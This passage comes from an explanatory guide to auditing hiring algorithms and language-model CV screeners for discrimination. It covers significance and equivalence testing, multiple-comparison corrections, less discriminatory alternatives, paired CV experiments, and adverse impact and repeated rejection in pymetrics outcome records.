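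None of these replies refutes the mathematics, but they give the auditor three things to record: who is harmed by each kind of error, how reliable the label is, and whether the organisation could reduce the harm by changing the consequences. The auditor should use these to name a primary measure, and should publish the other measures beside it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds the law and people's own perceptions of fairness as considerations in this choice.

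### Testing the four-fifths rule for chance

Even a well-chosen measure can differ between groups by luck. In the example used earlier to explain the four-fifths rule, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With an overall selection rate of 45%,

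z = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.10 ÷ 0.070 = 1.4.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is 1.96 or above, or -1.96 or below, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real difference. A gap at least as large as this one would happen about 16% of the time if there were no real difference, so the auditor can't rule out chance. The auditor also can't conclude that the tool treats men and women alike, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.59 to 1.09.

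The sample is too small. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, a test with 100 people in each group will detect the difference only about 30% of the time. This probability is the test's power. Auditors usually aim for 80% power, which here takes about 390 people per group. With 100 per group, the test would reach 80% power only if the women's true rate were about 31% or lower.

The four-fifths rule does not account for sampling error. If two groups of 100 each have a true selection rate of 45%, the lower observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher about 15% of the time. With 20 people per group, this happens about half the time. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, notes that ignoring sampling error makes the rule usable in enforcement but also easily triggered in small samples.

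In large samples, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a tool advances 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z is 2.8 but the ratio is 0.96. The difference is probably real and may still matter, since 200 more women would get an interview at the men's rate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. That rule filters out small gaps and chance results, but it would also exclude the gap in this example. An auditor should publish the ratio, the difference in rates, the interval and the numbers behind them, so that readers can apply another standard.

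The ratio of two selection rates can give a different impression from the difference between them. Rates of 5% and 2% have a ratio of 0.4 but differ by only 3 percentage points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference, and those rates would pass that test. But the rule actually requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so they would fail it badly.

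### Small groups and claims of equality

Samples are most often too small for combinations of characteristics, such as older disabled women. Ferrara and colleagues propose a method that adapts to sample size. If each group has at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable results, the auditor uses a standard significance test. Otherwise, the auditor starts by assuming that all selection rates are equally plausible, updates that assumption with the data and uses simulation to estimate the range of credible differences between groups.

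Some groups are too small for any method to show a significant disparity. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, the disparity for a group of fewer than 35 cannot be statistically significant, even if everyone in the group is rejected. With 35 people who each face a 90% chance of rejection, all of them will be rejected about 2.5% of the time. If the system rejects half of all people, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough for significance.

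The report should then state that the data cannot settle the question. The auditor can collect more months of data, run controlled tests with invented cases or read the individual files. Merging small groups into one "minority" group gives a more precise figure but can hide differences among the groups it combines.

An auditor needs an equivalence test to claim that groups fare equally. The auditor sets a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and claims equality only if the data rule out a larger gap. It also helps to report an interval for each result and the smallest effect the samples could detect with 80% power, as *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) does in its search for biases in language models. Of the 52 biases it detected, 17 had intervals that included zero.

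An interval that includes the pass limit can also be a sign that a verdict is fragile. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models while changing only numerical settings, such as how precisely the computer stores numbers. Its pass limit was a gap of 0.05. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the limit changed, while none of the other 43 did. Claims of equivalence were less stable. One model had a gap of 3.9 points and an interval well within the margin, but it no longer passed the equivalence test when the researchers switched to lower-precision numbers.

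### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit that covers many groups, jobs and measures will produce some statistically significant results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real disparity, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values (each the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed) from smallest to largest. The first of m values has a limit of 0.05 × 1/m, the second 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and reports that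 result along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor reports three disparities. Under Bonferroni, the limit is 0.01 for all five, so the auditor reports only one.

Either correction makes real disparities harder to find, and a company could exploit this by adding dozens of irrelevant comparisons. The auditor should therefore choose a few primary comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to investigate. Pooling all the comparisons into one test doesn't solve the problem, because an average can hide differences between jobs.

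### The four-fifths rule is not the legal test

In court, an impact ratio at most helps a claimant make the initial showing of a disparity. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, point out that US law has traditionally required claimants to show that a disparity is more than random variation, which an impact ratio cannot do alone. Researchers still often present the impact-ratio rule as law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, calls it the "dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States".

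In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), frames the legal question as whether the screening device measures what the job requires. A tool could fail that test with a ratio of 0.9 or pass it with a ratio of 0.7.

The rule is also losing its official status. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for disparate effects without regard to an employer's likely intent (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News Service, 2026). The office's opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts. In December, the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines (SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee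 Selection Guidelines*, 2026). National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC had said the planned change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

New York City's own law still requires audits to include impact ratios after the rescission. But an auditor who fails a tool solely for scoring below 0.8 now has even less legal authority to do so.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

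In the last step of a disparate-impact case, the claimant proposes a less discriminatory alternative. A second version of the same model may be enough, without a new kind of test or a different hiring process. Developers make many small choices when they train a model, some of them random, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

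Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are suitable.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable men selected | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unsuitable men selected | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Suitable women selected | 30 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Unsuitable women selected | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 155 of 200 | 155 of 200 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.94 |

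*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that an equally good model with less disparate impact almost always exists, and that the law should require a company to show that it made a reasonable search for such a model before using its own.

Much of the argument is about what counts as "equally good". Both models in the table are right 155 times, but Model 2 selects 21 unsuitable people and Model 1 only 15. An employer for which bad hires are costly could reject Model 2 for that reason. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, deal with this by fixing limits on both kinds of error and then looking for the model with the smallest disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion would require an alternative to be equally effective for the employer's purpose, and would treat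 almost any rational purpose as sufficient.

A claimant could also propose a useless alternative that looks perfect on the available data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the example of a rule that selects exactly the successful people in a company's old data and everyone in its new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no disparity on the new data. Developers normally detect this problem by testing a model on data they held back, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must also judge whether the alternative is reasonable, for example whether it is much more complex than the original.

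Sceptics object that a search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding one is computationally intractable in the worst case, but argue that this is unlikely to be an obstacle in practice. In some of their tests on real data, random retraining reduced the disparity on unseen cases without worsening performance.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when a company can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The company states what it costs to train another model and what a given reduction in disparity is worth. It keeps training until a statistical upper limit on the expected gain from one more model is below that cost, and it can show the calculation to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of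 a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10.

This makes it hard to defend a company that trained only one model, since retraining is often cheap. But the stopping rule covers only the kind of search the company chose. For example, sixty versions of a model that predicts medical costs would all predict the wrong thing. It is also unclear how much a company must spend. In 2020, the US housing department ruled out alternatives with "materially greater costs", then stated in 2023 that some added cost would not disqualify an alternative.

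An auditor should ask how many models the developer trained, how they compared on accuracy and disparity, and why the developer chose this one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that a developer who is free to choose among equally accurate models may therefore have a responsibility to justify the choice.

### How choosing after the results can produce a pass

A developer searching for a fairer model can end up choosing one that only looks fairer. Using mortgage data from Boston, Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1%, about twice that of the other types. On its best division, however, its gap was only 6.7%, the smallest of the four, so a developer who reported that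 division alone would have recommended the type with the largest average gap.

Results from one place also may not hold in another. When the researchers trained and tested the logistic regression model in one area of Boston, its gap was 8.7%, but in another area it was 30.6%.

A company can improve a model's fairness score by changing only how the model is evaluated. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict who had public health insurance and evaluated each in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared White people with everyone else or each racial group separately, whether they left out small groups, and which people they included, such as only residents of Los Angeles or only US citizens. The fairness score was the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates, from 0 (equal) to 1. For 94.5%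 of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full data and 0 under another evaluation.

Very small groups probably explain part of that spread. When Simson and colleagues compared every racial group separately, they used the largest gap between any two, and the smallest group made up 0.01% of the data, so a few people could decide the score. The manipulation is still just as much of a danger, because a company could leave out whichever tiny groups suit it and defend the choice as good statistics.

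*Fairness Hacking* distinguishes this kind of selection within one measure from switching between measures until one gives a pass. It treats the first as a multiple-comparisons problem. Correcting p-values does not help with the second, because each measure may be calculated correctly and leaving out the other results is misleading. A changed result does not prove bad faith either, since Tomar found that rerunning the same audit changed its recommendation 53.8% of the time.

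Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. As a further safeguard, an outside auditor can hold back a sample of cases that the developers never see and use it once, after they have chosen the model. Simson and colleagues suggest running every plausible evaluation and publishing the full set of results. If a model passes 2 of 28 evaluations, readers can then see the 26 failures too.

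## Controlled tests before the system is used

A paired test can show whether a tool reacts to an applicant's sex or to something else in the application, which results from past applicants cannot show. Before anyone's job depends on the tool, an auditor can submit two copies of one CV that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the name at the top. If the tool consistently favours one version, the applicant's qualifications cannot be the reason.

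Social scientists first used the method to test employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with names common among White Americans received 50% more calls than those with names common among Black Americans. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and again found that applications with Black names received fewer calls. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the same design to test how language models, the technology behind chatbots, screen job applicants.

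### Designing the test

Before testing, the auditor writes down the decision, the groups and the largest gap between groups that would count as a pass. Searching for a gap first and then testing it gives a different kind of result. For example, for *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write everyday scenarios, dropped those without a clear difference between groups and tried again up to three times. They collected 506 scenarios with a difference, but note that this does not show how common such differences are.

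The test cases should match what the tool will receive as closely as possible, including the real job description, prompt and settings. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of race, ethnicity or sex throughout.

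Every CV must appear equally often under each group's names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, broke this rule by accident in one part of their study. The CVs given Black names were weaker, with an average baseline rating of 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for those given White names. This produced an apparent racial gap of 0.32 points, which fell to 0.01 when they compared the same CVs under both groups' names.

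An auditor also needs several kinds of signal for each group, because even fifty names are only one kind. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Different lists of names changed the answers in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.99), but the effects of dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other signals. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the results suggested an advantage for Black users with some signals and a disadvantage with others.

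The auditor should check that the model can recognise the group each CV is meant to signal. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked four models to identify the group behind each CV. The models recognised almost all the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 48% of the Native American ones and 8% of the White ones. If a model does not recognise a group from the CV, a finding of no difference is weak evidence about how the model treats that group.

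Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor should submit identical inputs repeatedly to measure this noise. The spread of scores across groups must then be compared with the spread across the same number of identical runs. *AgentFairBench* at first compared the spread across six groups with the difference between only two identical runs, and interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected ratio is 2.25 even without bias.

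A test should also include a planted disparity, to show that the test can find one. Vohra and Ravikiran altered rankings of emergency patients by known amounts. When they planted a gap of 0.50 standard deviations, they recovered 0.48, but they could not distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

The auditor records the exact model version, full prompt, settings, date and every raw answer. Keita and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4o-mini in one experiment so that the developer could not change the model partway through.

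### A worked example

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of CVs to a screening tool, with these results.

| | Second group's copy advances | Second group's copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| First group's copy advances | 440 | 60 |
| First group's copy fails | 30 | 470 |

The 910 pairs with the same result for both copies say nothing about which group the tool favours. McNemar's test uses only the other 90. If group membership made no difference, they should split about evenly, and the test measures how far they depart from that:

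(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about 0.16% of the time. Gao and colleagues use a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3 here.

The tool advances 50% of the first group's copies and 47% of the second's. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 4.9. If the same rates came from 1,000 unrelated applicants in each group, z would be only 1.3 and the auditor could not rule out chance. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because differences between CVs no longer add noise.

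The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor who puts 20 pairs of names on each of 50 CVs has 1,000 pairs but only 50 different applicants, so the test will overstate the evidence. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advertisement, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole advertisements.

There can also be a problem when the gap is zero. If the pairs had split 60 to 60, neither group would have an overall advantage, yet 12% of the decisions would have changed. The auditor can compare that figure with how often the decision changes when the same CV is submitted twice. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in nearly one million CV summaries by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the applicant's name, but the evaluative wording did, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated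 hiring round, this made decisions less stable for every group without consistently harming any one of them. An ordinary audit might miss this instability.

### What size of gap should matter

The four-fifths rule is a poor guide here, because a gap of 3 percentage points can pass or fail depending on what share of people the tool advances. A paired test is also mainly relevant to direct discrimination, whose legal definition sets no minimum gap.

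A better starting point for judging a gap is the number of people it affects. If 20,000 women apply each year, a gap of 3 percentage points in selection rates means 600 fewer women reach the next stage. Small differences in scores can matter for the same reason. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men 0.3 points out of 100 lower than White men with the same qualifications. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, this difference lowered Black men's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points.

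The limit also determines how many pairs the test needs. If 9% of pairs have different results, as in the example, about 780 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 percentage points, and about 7,000 give the same chance of detecting a gap of 1 point. Processing that many CVs with software costs little, so a limit of 1 point is realistic for a large employer. The auditor can pass the tool only if an equivalence test rules out a gap larger than the limit in either direction, because favouring women over equally qualified men is also unequal treatment.

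### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran took their limits from Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, which tests how language models judge requests for charitable aid. The table lists both studies with the other main experiments.

| Study | Models and cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VoxDev | 5 models, about 361,000 invented CVs | Women scored higher than men, and most models scored Black men below White men |
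| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, 111 real CVs | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants once prompts included realistic details |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 24,024 Black–White pairs each | One 2023 model favoured White names by 2.12 points; later ones showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 |
| *AgentFairBench* | 4 models, 7,909 decisions | Small differences in four hiring tests, with White men's names scoring lowest |
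| Lukk | 14 models, 600 aid requests | Minorities did better in ratings, but some groups did worse in rankings |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models from 2026, 40,726 requests | None of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 mostly older models, 2,484 CVs in 12 versions | Salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |

Older studies often found that models showed the same bias as human employers. For example, a 2024 study at the University of Washington found that three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time when ranking CVs. In the newer experiments, gaps in favour of women or minorities are more common. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the later version of Gaebler and colleagues' paper, suggests that developers' efforts to remove bias after the initial training may have caused this, but says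 the cause is unclear.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but their "older generation" is one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the evidence for a general trend is thin. They also say GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers. Keita and colleagues give the gap from the same field experiment as 2.1 points, which would make the model about as biased as the employers.

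### Effects of realistic job details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that simple prompts can make a model look fairer than it will be in use. The models tested showed almost no bias when given a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points when given Meta's details. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

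The gap disappeared when the models had to give reasons before deciding. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant bias in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but their prompts were only a few sentences long and contained no company description. Their result does not show that the problem Karvonen and Marks found has gone away.

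### Why studies disagree on direction

The results differ partly because the studies asked the model different questions. GPT-3.5 favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked it whether to call an applicant and when Keita and colleagues asked it for a salary. It favoured women when asked for a score out of 100 in the experiment VoxDev describes. The CVs also differed, and the exact versions of the model may have differed, which may also explain some of the disagreement. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two studies of CV screening by the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither.

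Lukk proposed that rating applicants one at a time favours minorities and that ranking applicants side by side can penalise minorities. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. In hiring, their data rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of 0.067 places or more, the largest Lukk had reported for any group. Their test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size in lending and triage. They found a small advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings, 0.047 points on a five-point scale, but it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

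The way CVs are presented also affects the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one CV with different names, the models always ranked them equally. They also gave ties when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race. When asked what such a request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% when the four CVs also differed in quality. Lukk likewise found larger racial gaps when requests for aid were less obviously a test ($121 out of $10,000, compared with $36). An auditor should therefore submit CVs one at a time or mix them with others of different quality. The auditor should also rotate their order, because applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings.

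The result can also depend on how a test signals gender. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, the male and female versions differed in descriptive words as well as names: a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". A further experiment, with 300 CVs and four models, tested the two separately. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models and made no significant difference in GPT-4o-mini. The male-coded words raised it in all four. A reader who saw only the combined figure could mistake an effect largely of the wording for an effect of the name.

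### Prompts and changes to the model as remedies

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate, but the evidence that this works is weak. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a reminder of the law to a detailed statement of principles, and all the gaps they found in realistic settings appeared even with these instructions. Gaebler and colleagues added the federal anti-discrimination guidelines to their prompt for GPT-3.5 and saw the same general pattern of disparities as before. Keita and colleagues told five models to act as senior experts with fairness training. The gap in salary estimates grew in some and shrank in others, but it remained in all five.

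Asking a model for its reasons doesn't reliably expose the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or sex suggested by the CV changed. The model never mentioned race or sex in its written reasoning.

Removing names doesn't hide applicants' demographic identity if other details reveal it. In Karvonen and Marks' tests, models favoured applicants whose CVs had no name but mentioned a historically Black college. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine open models could infer demographic identity from the prose of anonymised CVs.

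Changing the model's internal calculations worked better. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks compared these numbers for texts about Black and White people and found the direction in which the averages differed. They then set every CV's value along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages were 2 and 4, every CV would get a 3. They did the same for sex. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even when the only sign of race was the college the candidate had attended.

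The correction lowered some models' scores on a general knowledge test, by less than half a point for two models but by 3.7 points for another. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model usually lacks. The researchers tested it only for Black and White people and for men and women, so an auditor cannot assume that it would help disabled or older applicants.

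### What a paired test cannot show

In a check for *AgentFairBench*, the names that signalled race also signalled social class, and no test that relies on names can fully separate the two. A gap between racial groups could therefore be partly a reaction to class. To test age, an auditor has to change something like graduation dates, which can also change how much experience the applicant appears to have. Names are also little use for testing disability. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment that instead added disability-related awards to a CV, which made GPT-4 rank it lower.

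Test cases may differ from real applications in ways that affect the results. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision. Keita and colleagues took their CVs from a public collection that replaced employers' names with a placeholder, and Karvonen and Marks usually left out a detailed job description. Real applications have gaps, errors and unusual careers, and a tool may treat groups differently in those cases. An auditor can reduce this problem by using the deployer's past applications with the identifying details changed.

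The most serious limit of paired tests is that they can miss disparities caused by information that really does differ between groups. The invented hiring model described earlier advanced everyone without a career gap. It never uses the name, so changing "James" to "Emily" on 1,000 CVs would not change a single decision. The model would pass the paired test perfectly, yet its impact ratio for women was 0.5. Gaebler and colleagues make the same point about a tool that deletes names before scoring. The auditor can test how a career gap affects a tool's decisions by adding one to half the CVs, but needs data on real applicants to know how many women and men have one.

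### When a test goes out of date

A paired test's result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, settings and type of output tested. In Gao and colleagues' tests of OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant racial gap. Of two Llama models released four months apart, the smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger showed no significant gap.

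The auditor should treat the result as out of date when:

- the vendor replaces or retrains the model;
- someone changes the prompt or adds new information to it, such as a company description;
- the tool starts to rank applicants instead of scoring them, or the employer moves the cut-off;
- the employer uses the tool for a different kind of job or in another country.

Some changes may not matter. Vohra and Ravikiran found no detectable effect from rewording their instructions or from having the model submit its decision through a software function. The only way to know whether the same is true of a particular tool is to repeat the test on it.

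Repeating the whole test is a burden for a company that retrains often, because each type of job may need dozens of matched CVs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes having language models write the CVs. This saves time, but the models could introduce their own stereotypes into the test, which is why Lukk wrote his cases by hand. A company could instead run a fixed set of checked pairs after every change, while the auditor holds back a second set. If the vendor won't announce its updates, the deployer can run the fixed set every month and investigate when the results shift by more than the usual noise.

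## Outcome records from systems in use

Outcome records list what happened to each real applicant or claimant. They can show disparities that a paired test misses, such as one caused by a penalty for career gaps. The outcomes depend on everything that a controlled test holds constant, including who applied, which settings the deployer chose and what staff did with the scores, so the records rarely show which of these caused a disparity.

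### How combining jobs can hide a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for warehouse and finance jobs, and 200 Black and 200 White people apply for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

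The ratio for each job is well below 0.8, but the combined rates are equal. Black applicants for finance jobs gain nothing when the vendor favours Black applicants for warehouse work. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses the same two kinds of job to explain how a vendor's combined figures can look fair.

Combining data from different jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in none of the jobs. Suppose an employer selects 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, with equal rates for men and women in each. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job and 20 men and 80 women apply for the second, the combined selection rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job before combining the data.

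### Adverse impact in the pymetrics data

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* applies this approach to records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants through online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could have confidential information removed from the paper but could not veto its findings.

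Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, on average 58% of those who apply for a position. The researchers count the others as rejected, because a position attracts about 2,400 applications and staff cannot read them all. They had no data on whom the employers interviewed or hired.

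Across all applications, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The results changed when the researchers tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Group | Selection rate overall | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
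|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Before the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. If the software had recommended applicants to the affected positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

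Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 17% of those positions had adverse impact against them. Only 17 positions (1.75%) disadvantaged women as a whole, but 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but the researchers could not tell whether the models selected good employees or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. Stanford HAI's statement that the software "discriminated" in these positions is therefore stronger than the paper's claim.

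Pooling data across jobs is at least one clear reason earlier audits missed these disparities. Researchers at pymetrics had published selection rates for all applications combined, and those rates gave no cause for concern, but US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. A worked example in New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to merge data from every employer a vendor serves. A vendor that followed it could report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without mentioning any of the 82 positions.

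A second study, which pymetrics funded, inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. That check could not cover later applicants. Applicants for a particular job may differ from the people whose data the company used to test the model. This could explain why a disparity appeared in use, but the researchers did not test it.

About 60% of the applicants have no recorded race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race, and could therefore test for adverse impact against Black applicants in fewer than half of the 1,746 positions. They expect their results to understate the total, since some affected applicants and positions are missing. This is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the share of positions with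 adverse impact could be higher or lower among those they could not test.

### The same people rejected repeatedly

Because pymetrics serves many employers, its records also show what happens when one person applies to several of them. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, only about 3% would be rejected from all four. In a more exact comparison using each position's own rejection rate, the researchers found more repeated rejection than chance would produce for every number of applications. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or only about 21 people, were rejected from all ten.

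This is partly because pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for later applications. It also used 42 of its models at more than one company, though few applicants were assessed by the same model twice.

The researchers suggest that this pattern may be specific to screening by a single vendor. They compared it with the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters designed their invented CVs to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Employers deciding independently would also keep rejecting the same people if they wanted the same skills. The researchers had no measure of ability and acknowledge that this limits their finding on repeated rejection, though not their finding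 on adverse impact.

They also tested whether applying more times would help, by running 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52. They then limited each applicant to models used for jobs that similar applicants had applied for. An applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

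### Seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa

The pymetrics data end with the recommendation. Galdón-Clavell tried to follow candidates further in the audit of Barcelona Activa, the city employment agency whose 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies she compared with the labour force. A vacancy goes through seven stages:

1. An employer sends in the vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
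3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. The platform returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

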